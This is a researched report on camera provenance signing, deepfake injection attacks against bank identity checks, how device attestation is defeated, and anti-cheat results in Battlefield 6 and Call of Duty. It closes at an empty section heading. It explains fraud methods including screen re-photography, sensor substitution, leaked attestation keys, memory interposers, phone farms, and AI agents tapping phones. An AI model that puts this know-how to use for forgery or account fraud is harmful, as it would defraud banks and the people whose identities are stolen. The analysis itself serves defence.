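A forger can also get a signed fake without exploiting any flaw in the standard or the camera. If the forger displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with an unmodified Pixel 10, a newspaper that checks the photograph will find a valid signature and credentials correctly showing that a camera took it.

Sony has tried to detect photographs of flat surfaces, such as screens, by recording depth. Its cameras can collect 3D information at the moment of exposure, which Sony's server uses to test whether the subject was three-dimensional. Sony began offering its signing system to news organisations in 2023 and opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. A signing licence for still images costs $24.99 a year. Licence holders can issue one verification report a month for free and pay for more.

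The test helps detect photographs of a monitor, but Stout notes that it cannot reach a result in some conditions. A photograph of a painting or a letter would presumably not pass as three-dimensional, even though the photographer has done nothing wrong. A staged scene with actors would pass. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that the service verifies how someone created a photo, not whether what it supposedly shows is true.

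A forger who opens the device can bypass the lens. In most cameras and phones, the image sensor sends its data to the processor without encryption or proof of origin. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, warns that an attacker can replace the sensor with other hardware and feed in synthetic video, which the device will treat as its own recording. Similar substitutions threaten the live video that banks use to check identity.

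Jang proposes that the sensor and processor authenticate each other and that the sensor attach a cryptographic code to every frame. The processor would check the code and sign the finished picture inside a TEE. Signing there would also keep the key out of the camera's ordinary software, from which security researchers have extracted keys in older Canon and Nikon cameras. But an authenticated sensor will record an image shown on a monitor in front of it, so the design would also need a depth test like Sony's.

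### Credentials that disappear

Most pictures that people see online have passed through a messaging app or a social network, and their credentials are often lost along the way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip them. According to C2PA's own security documentation, the standard does not protect against someone removing the credentials completely. Android Authority tested a Pixel 10 and found it much easier to delete the credentials than to fake them.

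One remedy is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture itself that can survive an upload. It holds too little information to replace the manifest, but it can contain a reference number for a copy of the manifest stored online. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends using the two together.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, but its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* reached cautious conclusions about combining a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a soft hash that stays similar after small changes. The report examined 60 possible combinations of results from checking all three after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the signer had produced, with the signer's description unchanged.

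All 20 depend on an exact match with a manifest, either still attached to the file or recovered through the watermark. If a social network compresses the flood photo, the watermark may still lead to the stored manifest, but the hash will no longer match. The newspaper would learn that the picture probably came from a signed original, but couldn't confirm that nobody had changed anything important.

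The 20 combinations are also based on the assumption that a company created and signed the media in a secure data centre. Microsoft concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot offer the same confidence and needs a secure enclave, a protected area in its hardware, to make its credentials trustworthy. It also wants validation tools to account for how secure the signing device was.

Accurate credentials can mislead people too. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a genuine photo. The tool correctly records the edit, and a social network that displays only a short label may mark the picture as AI-modified. People who want to dismiss the photo can then point to the label. Microsoft recommends showing viewers where the edit occurred and, if possible, a small copy of the original. It also suggests that public tools show only high-confidence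 results by default and leave weaker evidence to forensic specialists.

### Photographers who cannot get a trusted certificate

C2PA's standard is free to use, and anyone can write software for it without joining the organisation. But to get a certificate that leads back to C2PA's trust list, a developer has to put the product through the evaluation, accept the legal agreement and pay whatever the certificate authority charges.

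Suppose a volunteer project publishes a free photo editor. It can write correctly formed credentials, but the newspaper's software will not recognise the signer unless the project completes the process. Even then, a user who modifies the editor could lose access to certificates, because an authority that checks for the approved app, as Google's does, would refuse the altered copy. Even if the user only crops a properly signed photo from a Pixel, the original signature will no longer match the cropped file.

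C2PA rejects comparisons with digital rights management, which restricts what people can do with films or music, because Content Credentials do not restrict the use of a file. That is correct, and an unsigned photo opens like any other. But unsigned photos will be at a disadvantage if editors, insurers or courts begin to expect a signature.

How suspicious an editor should be of an unsigned photo depends on how many genuine photographers sign theirs. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 genuine photos and 100 fakes, and none of the fakes has valid camera credentials. If 5% of the genuine photos are signed, fakes make up 9.5% of the unsigned photos, compared with 9.1% of all photos, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% of the genuine photos are signed, half of the unsigned photos are fake. The editor would then have good reason to be suspicious, but the other half would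 be genuine photos that were taken with equipment that cannot sign or that lost their credentials before reaching the newspaper.

An editor could reduce this unfairness by asking whether the photographer could have signed the picture. If a witness has a ten-year-old phone, a genuine picture and a fake would both arrive unsigned, so missing credentials are no evidence against the witness. They are more informative if the file's ordinary metadata lists a Pixel 10 as the camera. Android Authority recommends treating missing credentials in that case as a warning sign, though an innocent edit or upload could also have removed them.

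There is not yet good evidence on how viewers will react. *Media Integrity and Authentication* says people may become more sceptical of unsigned media as signatures spread, and calls for research on how they respond to a mix of signed and unsigned files. It raises particular concern about people who record human rights abuses without access to a signing camera, because their recordings may be both important and easy for the accused to dismiss.

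### California's law on cameras

California will soon require manufacturers to build provenance records into new cameras. Assembly Bill 853, which the state enacted on 13 October 2025, amends its AI Transparency Act and introduces duties in stages:

- **2 August 2026:** Companies that provide large generative AI systems had to start marking their output and offering a free detection tool.
- **1 January 2027:** Large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show users what it contains. According to Microsoft's summary, they must also preserve it where technically feasible, which could reduce the loss of credentials on upload.
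- **1 January 2028:** The duties for makers of capture devices begin.

Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the last stage covers only cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after that date. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, the device must offer to add a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date, and this feature must be on by default. Manufacturers must comply only as far as technically feasible. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation.

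The section does not require a particular assurance level or hardware attestation. This gives small manufacturers more ways to comply, but it may produce weak evidence. Microsoft warns that the law's broad reference to accepted standards could lead platforms to display ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, as if it were reliable.

The California Legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), predicted that the rules would allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". The law does not declare unsigned pictures fake, and treating them as fake would misclassify many genuine ones, because cameras already on sale before 2028 are exempt and will remain in use for years, and owners of newer ones can turn the record off.

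## Keeping fake video out of remote identity checks

Banks and public agencies also depend on pictures from cameras they do not control. A customer who opens an account from home usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or records a short video. According to ABN AMRO's *About identification*, the Dutch bank asks for a selfie when a customer submits an ID by smartphone or tablet.

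Software then examines the document, compares the applicant's face with the photo on it, and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera (liveness detection). Some services let the software decide, while others have a human operator review only doubtful cases or every case, or interview the applicant by video call.

### In front of the lens or behind it

In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video, and the camera records it normally. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's picture with other material before the bank's software analyses it. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, lists real recordings of a victim, deepfakes and entirely AI-generated faces among the things an attacker might inject.

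Presentation attacks are easier to detect from the picture, because the camera can record traces of the screen or mask along with the face. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, said in 2024 that the best liveness detection easily recognises a screen, and that this gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera (Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*).

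An injected video has no screen to detect, and the footage may be genuine. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, points out that real footage of an identity-theft victim can pass image analysis. In June 2026 India's Home Ministry warned that fraudsters obtain such footage through video calls and fake job interviews, where they persuade victims to make particular facial movements (IANS, *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre*, 2026).

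Banks can make old recordings less useful by asking for movements in an unpredictable order. If the only possible orders are left then right and right then left, a prepared video will match half the time. Five different movements can be arranged in 120 orders, so one video would match fewer than 1% of checks. The ISO/IEC draft suggests using more than a hundred orders for this reason. It also requires the bank's server to choose the order, since a fraudster could change a choice made on the phone.

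A live face swap can get around this defence. The fraudster follows the instructions while software puts the victim's face over their own. Because there is no time to correct errors, live swaps tend to have more visible flaws than prepared videos.

A flaw of this kind led to an arrest in Spain in August 2026. Police accuse a man in Murcia of making 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates, which people can use for legally recognised signatures. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used face-changing software in live video checks, along with forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated their security features. The software failed briefly and the camera showed his real face. SC Media does not report how many attempts succeeded. A bank can't rely on such failures to expose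 fraud, and the tests in *DF26* showed that detectors often do poorly on fakes from generators they were not trained on.

### The path from the camera to the server

Attestation does not examine the picture. It lets the bank restrict which devices and apps can send one. Suppose the bank accepts video only from its own app, on phones that pass App Attest or meet Play Integrity's device tier. The result depends on where the fake enters:

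| Attack | Does attestation help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An emulator imitates a phone | Yes | The emulator has no key from a phone's secure hardware |
| An altered operating system supplies video in place of the camera | Yes | The phone's evidence shows that it did not start an approved system |
| An altered app takes video from another source | Yes | The app fails the integrity check |
| Someone replaces the video during upload | Yes, if the app includes a hash of the video in the signed request | The hash no longer matches |
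| An attacker takes control of a certified phone after it starts | Often not | The phone started correctly and can still pass |
| Other hardware replaces the phone's image sensor | Often not | The phone's software is unchanged |
| A genuine phone films a screen | No | The phone, app and camera are all working properly |
| A browser on an ordinary PC receives video from a virtual camera | No | The website gets no attestation of the camera |

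Phones are a harder target than PCs even without attestation. According to the ISO/IEC draft, an attacker on a phone may need full administrative control and skill in analysing apps, though ready-made altered versions of Android can reduce the work. Attestation can reveal the altered system, whoever built it.

An app also gives the bank more ways to test the camera. The app can change the camera's focus and check that the picture changes to match, or compare movement in the video with the phone's motion sensor readings. According to the draft, a web page has less control over a webcam. An altered app could fake the sensor readings, so the bank has more reason to trust them if the app has passed an integrity check.

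On a PC, the browser accepts whatever the operating system presents as a camera, including a program that plays a video file. The bank can look for signs of such a program, but *Virtual camera detection* (2025) calls this inherently difficult because virtual cameras, operating systems and hardware vary so much that no single feature is likely to identify all the fakes. It also found little academic research on the methods companies already use. Apple's Private Access Tokens can show that a visitor has a genuine Mac, but they contain no information about where the video comes from.

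Attestation could in principle extend to the camera itself, as Jang proposes with authenticated image sensors. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation in camera firmware possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many consumer cameras have no such protection.

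A fraudster who can no longer inject video may go back to filming a screen. This still helps the bank, because liveness detection is better at recognising screens than injected video. The European experts also regard presentation attacks, in which the fraudster shows the camera a screen or mask, as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas someone who finds a way to inject video can repeat it many times. So an attested app and liveness detection work better together than either does alone, although a screen or mask good enough to fool the liveness software would defeat both.

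### What laboratories test

In October 2024, the European standards body CEN approved CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the first specification dedicated to detecting injection attacks. It was provisional, initially valid for three years, and a new edition followed in 2026. The ISO/IEC draft builds on the CEN specification and should become an international standard in 2027. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported that the laboratory iBeta began testing products against the CEN specification in June 2026, at levels up to 3, the highest.

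The April 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines the levels as follows:

| Level | Minimum variety of attacks | Time for the evaluation | Attacks the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Basic | None; the developer declares that the product meets minimum requirements | Self-assessment, or two to three person-days at an evaluation centre | Up to "basic" |
| 2, Substantial | 10 kinds of fake and two injection methods | 25 person-days | Up to "moderate/substantial" |
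| 3, High | 15 kinds of fake and three injection methods | At least 30 person-days | Up to "high" |

The laboratory rates an attack by adding points for the time, skill, information, equipment and access it requires. It scores developing the attack and repeating it separately. Suppose an expert needs 14 working days to develop an attack with ordinary equipment and public information. This adds 6 points for time and 5 for expertise. If someone proficient but less expert can then repeat the attack within a day, that adds 3 points for time and 2 for expertise. If nothing else makes the attack harder, the total is 16, which is in the "basic" range of 10 to 19. An operator who watches remotely would add 5 points and raise the rating to "enhanced basic".

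A product fails if the laboratory finds an attack at or below the required rating and can repeat it. It can pass at level 2 even if an attack rated "high" fooled it. A pass means the laboratory found no repeatable attack at or below the required rating in the time available. It does not measure what share of real attacks the product will stop.

The laboratory must also run at least 300 checks with genuine users. The draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of these checks. A bank might find that rate far too high, so it needs to know the product's actual rejection rate as well as whether it passed.

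The specification excludes two subjects that matter to a bank with an attested app: presentation attacks, which have their own standard, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold keys. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish adoption of the new edition, keeps both exclusions. A laboratory may test whether a product detects emulators, but the bank still has to rely on Google, Apple and the phone's manufacturer for the strength of the keys behind an attestation.

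Biometric Update reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity-checking services, already requires tests and documented evidence on injection attacks.

### Results from the US government

The US Department of Homeland Security has independently tested several parts of the process at its Maryland Test Facility. The liveness tests covered presentation attacks, so they did not measure how well the products resist injection attacks.

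The department evaluated 18 liveness systems, six of which asked the user to do something. One from Identy.io had the best result against attacks, accepting none of those in the test (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). But it rejected 6% of genuine users, more than the department's limit, so a bank that chose a product by its attack score alone could turn away about one honest applicant in 17. Only Paravision's system met the stricter goal for genuine users, with a rejection rate below 0.5% (Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*).

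Some companies did better at face matching. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five of 16 vendors met all the goals in matching tests with 1,632 volunteers. The department ran both the matching and liveness tests on consumer smartphones, so the results may not apply to bank applicants who use webcams.

Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that none of the seven systems was robust and only one met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents. Attestation does not help with this weakness, because it can show that a genuine phone photographed a card but not that the card is genuine. In the Murcia case, an attested app might have blocked the face-changing software, but the forged documents and lighting rig would still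 have been in front of the lens.

### A man with 47 bank accounts

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court convicted a man who had opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. It sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than 13,000 euros (Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026)). Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank, among other things (Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026)).

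DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), written before the verdict, reports that the man passed the selfie check with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. The bank discovered the fraud after one application combined a woman's ID with a selfie of a man. In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes and blamed someone who he said controlled his computer remotely.

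iProov (2026), which sells face verification, writes that all the applications went through the bank's mobile process. DutchNews.nl does not explain how the images entered that process. If he injected them, a strict app and device check might have stopped him. If he photographed them on a screen with an ordinary phone, it would not have.

Neither the two criminal cases nor the industry's figures establish how common these attacks are. Biometric Update cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, from a market report and buyer's guide that it produced with the research firm Goode Intelligence. The forecast counts attacks, such as replays, emulators and tampering with the connections between programs, rather than accounts opened or money stolen. One fraudster with an automated tool could account for many of them.

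### Whether to keep the browser

A bank that accepts applications only through an attested app blocks the easiest way to inject fake video. It can also limit how often someone applies from the same phone, for example with Google's device recall. If ABN AMRO had allowed only one account per phone, opening 47 accounts would have required 47 phones, or 4,700 euros at 100 euros each. That cost might make a small fraud unprofitable, but it would matter less to someone who expects to steal thousands through each account. The limit would also inconvenience families who share a phone.

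An app-only rule shuts out applicants who have no suitable phone or whose phone runs an operating system that fails the bank's attestation check. Some of them could have applied from a PC, but an equally easy browser route would weaken the protection the attested app provides, just as offering puzzles weakens reCAPTCHA's phone scan.

The bank can keep the browser route and make it harder to abuse. It could require a video call with an operator, who can ask unexpected questions or have the applicant pass a hand in front of their face. Calls take staff time, which limits how many attempts one person can make, but the Murcia suspect allegedly targeted live video checks 38 times. The bank could also give browser applicants a low payment limit until they provide more evidence. This would not suit a company that issues certificates for legally recognised signatures, because a fraudster can do serious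 damage with one certificate.

Checking the applicant in person removes the remote camera. The ISO/IEC draft allows laboratories to rate an attack "not practical" when a trained person stands close by and examines the applicant thoroughly. A branch or post office may be the safest alternative for someone without an approved phone, but it is of little use to people who live far from one or cannot easily leave home.

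## How attestation is beaten and what it has been shown to stop

A bank that accepts applications only from attested phones can still lose money to fraud in two ways. A fraudster can submit a false attestation, using an obtained signing key or a faked verdict, or can apply from an ordinary approved phone that passes the check. Attestation rarely makes fraud impossible, so its value depends largely on how much more expensive it makes fraud.

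### Leaked keys and faked verdicts

The simplest trick is to make an altered phone look like an approved one. On Android 12 and earlier, Play Integrity's device tier accepts software evidence from models that cannot supply hardware evidence, so an altered phone can be disguised as one of those models. Google has a good chance of noticing once thousands of phones are disguised in the same way. Someone using a single phone may go unnoticed for much longer, so the trick suits a hobbyist or a careful thief better than someone who opens accounts in bulk.

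The strong tier always requires hardware evidence, and to fake it an attacker needs a leaked attestation key. Educated Guesswork's *Do you know what your computer is running?* explains that manufacturers usually give each security chip its own secret so that verifiers can block only that chip if its secret leaks. Extracting the secret is supposed to require a physical attack, which is hard to do at home and may destroy the device, but the article says people have a long history of doing it with software alone. On older Android phones with shared factory keys, verifiers can only block the whole batch.

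A leaked key works until Google discovers the leak and revokes the key, and the bank's server fetches the updated revocation list. Google usually revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, but how long discovery takes depends largely on the attacker. A key on public sale will probably attract attention quickly, while one that a single gang uses sparingly could last for months.

An attacker can do serious damage with a leaked key even if it is revoked within days. Suppose a script uses the key to open one account a minute, and Google revokes it after five days. By then the script has opened 7,200 accounts, and revocation does not close any of them. A bank that checks hardware certificates itself can search its records for accounts that used the revoked key, although if phones share a factory key, the search would also return honest customers. A bank that relies on Play Integrity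 has stored only verdict labels, so it would have to request a new verdict from each phone. Revocation also has no effect if verifiers don't check the revocation list, as happened with some photo-checking tools after the Nikon flaw.

### Server enclaves and a $1,000 device

In autumn 2025 researchers extracted attestation keys from servers, not phones. The keys came from the main processors that cloud companies use for confidential computing, which lets a customer process private data on a rented server without the operator seeing it. The data is processed in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the server signs an attestation that it is running the customer's code.

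Both attacks place a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it writes to memory, but the same data written to the same location produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who watches the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and eventually work out a key.

Researchers disclosed the first attack, WireTap, on 30 September. It worked on Intel's SGX in servers with the older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. With the stolen key, the researchers forged SGX attestations that Intel's verification library accepted. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs for privacy, and received a secret seed that the network gives only to trusted machines.

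The second, *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, followed on 28 October. It extended the method to DDR5 memory and to newer Intel and AMD technology at about the same cost. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000. The researchers reported taking secret attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to The Hacker News (2025). Even a verifier that required the latest patches would have accepted the forgeries. The attacker also has to compromise the core of the operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, but someone who owns the server can do that.

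AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because AMD does not design this technology to resist physical attacks. That is defensible for a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring when attestation is meant to stop a machine's owner from lying about it, since the owner can open the case at any time. WireTap's researchers advised networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted node, however good the attestation looks.

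The results do not transfer directly to phones because phones have no memory slot for an interposer, and many keep their keys in a separate secure chip meant to withstand this kind of attack. But the server attacks show how far the price of a hardware attack can fall once somebody looks for a cheap method.

### Approved phones without patches

An attacker who cannot forge an attestation may be able to take over a phone that passes legitimately. Play Integrity's device tier sets no limit on the age of a phone's security updates, so a certified phone can miss years of fixes and still pass.

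This helps criminals in two ways. Malware can exploit a published flaw on an honest customer's phone, which will still pass attestation because it started correctly. A fraudster can also buy an old certified phone because its flaws are well known, let it start normally, and then exploit one of those flaws to take control. The bank's check for altered systems would catch someone who installed a modified version of Android, but it would probably miss someone who took control after a normal start.

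The strong tier's one-year limit narrows the gap on Android 13 and later. But Android's fixes come out monthly, so a phone can be eleven months behind and still meet the rule. A bank can set a tighter limit by reading the patch level in the hardware certificate, though it will then refuse more customers whose phone manufacturers have stopped sending updates.

### Genuine phones with someone else in control

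Phone farms produce correct attestations without breaking anything, because every phone is real, starts an approved operating system and runs the genuine app.

Educated Guesswork describes a related trick in which a thief gives the victim an altered phone that forwards each touch to a real iPhone elsewhere and displays that iPhone's screen. The article is about stealing passwords, but the real iPhone in this setup cannot detect who made each touch. An AI agent can likewise view the screen and send back taps. Google's app access risk signal may miss an agent that watches the screen through a camera and operates the phone from outside, because such an agent needs no permissions on the phone.

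People paid to open accounts are even harder to spot by device. Someone who accepts a few euros to do this for a stranger has a real fingerprint and their own phone with an ordinary history. The bank may catch them through later payments, but device checks are not meant to detect this kind of fraud.

### The price of a fake account

For someone who needs many accounts, the effect of attestation comes down to a sum:

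cost per fake account = device cost ÷ accounts per device + labour + losses from bans

The figures below are illustrative. A phone costs 100 euros, has no resale value and is used only to open accounts. Labour costs 10 cents an account. The service bans one new account in five before it becomes useful, so the attacker must open five accounts to keep four, which adds a quarter to the cost of each account kept. In the last row, people with their own phones charge the attacker 3 euros for each account they open.

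| Method | Device cost per account | Labour | Losses from bans | Cost per usable account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, no device check | €0.00 | €0.10 | €0.03 | €0.13 |
| Phone farm, 200 accounts per phone | €0.50 | €0.10 | €0.15 | €0.75 |
| Phone farm, 5 accounts per phone | €20.00 | €0.10 | €5.03 | €25.13 |
| Phone farm, 1 account per phone | €100.00 | €0.10 | €25.03 | €125.13 |
| Paid people, 1 account each | €0.00 | €3.00 | €0.75 | €3.75 |

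Attestation without a limit raises the price of an account from 13 to 75 cents. A spammer who earns 50 cents from each account would lose money at that price, but it would not deter a criminal who expects to move 2,000 euros through each one.

A limit of five accounts per phone has a much larger effect, and a limit of one looks prohibitive for most purposes. But the attacker can choose the cheapest method, and with these figures paying people costs 3.75 euros however strict the limit is. Tightening the limit from five accounts to one therefore achieves little against anyone who can recruit enough helpers. Recruiting thousands of them is slow and some will reveal the scheme, a real obstacle that the calculation leaves out.

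Cheap AI makes the device check more valuable here because it lowers the cost of labour but not of phones. If an agent cuts labour from 10 cents to 1 cent, the script's cost falls by nine-tenths, to just over a cent, while the farm with five accounts per phone saves 11 cents out of 25 euros.

A leaked key can undo the limit until it is revoked. If a key costs 500 euros and yields 7,200 accounts before revocation, it adds 7 cents to the cost of each account, bringing the total to 21 cents. A server operator who sees thousands of new accounts under one attestation key should be suspicious, but if it is a factory key, the operator has to allow for a whole batch of legitimate phones sharing it.

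Reselling each phone for 60 euros would cut the attacker's cost per account under the strictest limit from 125.13 euros to 50.13 euros. If the bank has used Google's device recall to record the phone, the record survives a factory reset, and the next owner may find the phone's allowance already used up.

Activision (2026), the publisher of the *Call of Duty* shooting games, has applied the same reasoning to cheating. It now requires a text-message check from free-to-play PC players who do not own a recent title in the series. The company wants to make it harder for banned players to return with new accounts, since a ban has little effect if a new account is free.

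### Battlefield 6 before and after

Some of the best public figures on device checks come from games, because publishers observe every match and a few report how many included a cheater. Cheaters own their PCs and often run software that interferes with the game, for instance by showing opponents behind walls. This software can hide from the game's defences if it loads before Windows or takes control of the Windows kernel.

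Electronic Arts (EA) released *Battlefield 6* in October 2025 with an anti-cheat system called Javelin. On PCs the game requires Secure Boot, a setting that makes the firmware start only software with an accepted signature. EA's main measure is the match infection rate, the share of matches affected by at least one confirmed or suspected cheater.

*Battlefield 6*, a post by EA community manager EA_Leeuw, reported that during the open beta the share of fair matches rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%, while the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. EA was also tuning its detection systems during the beta, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from Secure Boot. In the week after launch, cheating affected about 2% of matches. About 1.5% of PC players still could not turn Secure Boot on.

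The rate did not stay at 2%:

| Date | Match infection rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | 3.60% | EA had begun to detect six more "stealth" cheats |
| 11 May | 5.61% | The day before ranked play and several new detections |
| 19 May | 3.14% | One week after they went live |
| 31 May | 5.09%, later revised to 5.52% | Many cheats now imitated a working TPM |
| 30 June | 6.59%, or 4.62% under a new definition | EA was warning players to fix their TPMs |
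| 13 to 15 July | 5.74%, new definition | The first ranked season was still running |
| 25 August | 2.89%, new definition | Three days before EA announced strict TPM enforcement |
| 30 September | 3.41%, new definition | The first full month of enforcement |

The clearest change came in May, when the rate fell by 44% in eight days after EA switched on detections it had been saving for the start of ranked play. Cheat makers then found a way round some of them. EA had been lenient with PCs whose manufacturers had not fully implemented the TPM, so that their owners could play. According to the May metrics in EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), most cheat developers switched to faking or emulating TPM compliance at about the time the rate reached its low. By the end of the month, the rate was back above 5%.

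EA worked with motherboard manufacturers to fix the faults, put warnings in the game and announced strict enforcement on 28 August. Three weeks earlier it had predicted "a good positive impact" from the change, but the monthly figures don't show one. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the match infection rate fell from 4.64% and reached its low before enforcement began. In September the rate moved between 3.27% and 3.64%, according to *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026). EA credited new detections with keeping it stable.

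Enforcement may still have helped. Without it the rate might have climbed again, as it did in late May, and EA wanted to release other detections that depend on a working TPM. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it helped, because EA changed several things at once for everyone.

### Who failed the TPM check

In its August update, EA reported that 98.76% of players already met the requirement. It described most of the other 1.24% as emulating a TPM, faking compliance or having links to bots or cheating.

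These accounts cannot all have belonged to regular cheaters in ordinary matches. If half of the 1.24% had cheated in every match they played, and each match drew 64 players at random, about a third of all matches (1 − 0.9938⁶⁴) would have had a cheater. The highest rate in EA's summer figures was 6.59%. EA bans most cheaters within their first few matches or hours, which probably explains part of the gap. Some accounts may have run bots in matches of their own. Others may have belonged to people who emulated a TPM because their PC lacked a working one, and strict enforcement shuts those people out along with the cheaters.

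The infection rate is partly an estimate, and PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* summed up the method behind it as "just trust me bro". The rate counts suspects whom EA cannot prove guilty, and EA recalculates it as evidence comes in. The rate for 31 December fell from 3.09% to 2.28% when it was recalculated a month later. In August, EA found that repeated reports against skilled players, especially those in vehicles, were inflating the rate. Excluding players who had passed repeated reviews cut the June figure by 30%, which is as large as many of the effects the rate might be used to measure.

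That judgment seems a little harsh, because EA published the months in which its defences failed and showed the old and new definitions side by side. Google has disclosed less about its 80% figure on app abuse. EA also warned against judging success by the number of bans. Blocked attempts rose from 277,649 in July to 439,945 in September, which could mean better blocking, more cheating or both.

### Call of Duty: Black Ops 7

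Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) said PC players would need a TPM and Secure Boot to play *Black Ops 7*, both in the beta and after its November launch. A Microsoft service verifies the PC's security settings remotely. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) calls this stronger than the checks that most games run on the player's own machine, and the reasoning is sound because a cheat that controls the machine can alter the result of a local check.

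By the end of the beta, nearly 99% of matches had no cheater in them and the median cheater lasted three matches before detection, according to GamesBeat's *Activision says its anti-cheat worked for Call of Duty*. Activision called these its best beta results ever. PC Gamer's *Activision anti-cheat team goes on another victory lap* suggested that readers might doubt the number. Such doubts are reasonable because a publisher can count only the cheaters it knows about or suspects. The beta also had the requirement from the start, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison. By February 2026 Activision was reporting only that the "vast majority" of matches had been free of cheaters since launch.

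The company extended the requirement to its free game *Warzone* in December 2025. Some players complained that remote attestation failed on their PCs, which PC Gamer noted can happen when the firmware is out of date. In June 2026, Activision began putting players who fail attestation into separate matching pools (*RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update*, 2026), where they can keep playing, mostly against each other. This resembles a bank giving an unattested phone a low payment limit, though honest players in that pool will presumably meet more cheaters than before.

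Both publishers also struggle with cheating that leaves the PC untouched. Devices such as the Cronus Zen sit between the controller and the machine and can run scripts that adjust the player's aim. The PC can be genuine, as can a phone that an AI agent is tapping on. EA and Activision rely on other detection methods, bans and pressure on manufacturers. Activision reports that nearly two-thirds of players temporarily banned for using such a device do not use it again when they return.

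### Linux players

GamingOnLinux reported in *Battlefield 6 releases today and it will not be playable* (2025) that Javelin kept *Battlefield 6* from running on any Linux system at launch, including Valve's handheld Steam Deck. EA had already blocked Linux in another shooter, *Apex Legends*, in October 2024. EA_Mako, another community manager, called Linux a path for "a variety of impactful exploits and cheats".

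A few months later the game's director reported a "meaningful reduction" in cheating. GamingOnLinux's *Blocking Linux / Steam Deck in Apex Legends* (2025) accepted that blocking Linux had apparently worked. It said this was because cheat makers like to work on Linux, where anti-cheat software lacks the deep access it has on Windows, not because Linux players cheat more. A developer of the survival game *Rust* had said much the same about dropping Linux in 2019.

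Readers of the article pointed out that EA's chart had no axis labels, that the decline seemed to start before the block, and that EA had added other security measures at the same time. These objections are fair, and they leave the size of the effect unknown, but they do not show that there was no effect.

Blocking Linux is also a choice, and other publishers have avoided it. In April 2026 Rocket League (2026) made anti-cheat software compulsory for online PC play but continued to support Linux and the Steam Deck. According to TweakTown, EA itself has advertised for an engineer whose tasks include planning Javelin support for Linux.

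### From cheating to fraud

These numbers may not apply to banks. Cheating in a shooter often requires altered software on the cheater's machine, which Secure Boot and a TPM are good at exposing, but a phone farm can open accounts without altering any software. The games are therefore a favourable test of attestation, and even there the published rates rose and fell with each new detection and workaround.

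Thieves also have a stronger incentive to persist than game cheats. A cheat mostly wants to win, and may give up if cheating becomes expensive or tedious. A thief who expects thousands of euros from an account can put up with expense and tedium that would deter nearly any player. Game publishers also see cheating as it happens, whereas a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains weeks later.

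The May episode does apply to banks. EA made an exception for honest people with faulty hardware, and cheat developers were imitating that hardware within about a week of having a strong reason to. EA already knew about the techniques they used. A bank that accepts weaker evidence from certain older phones has made a similar exception, and it should keep payment limits low on those phones from the start.

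## Who is shut out by lists of approved systems

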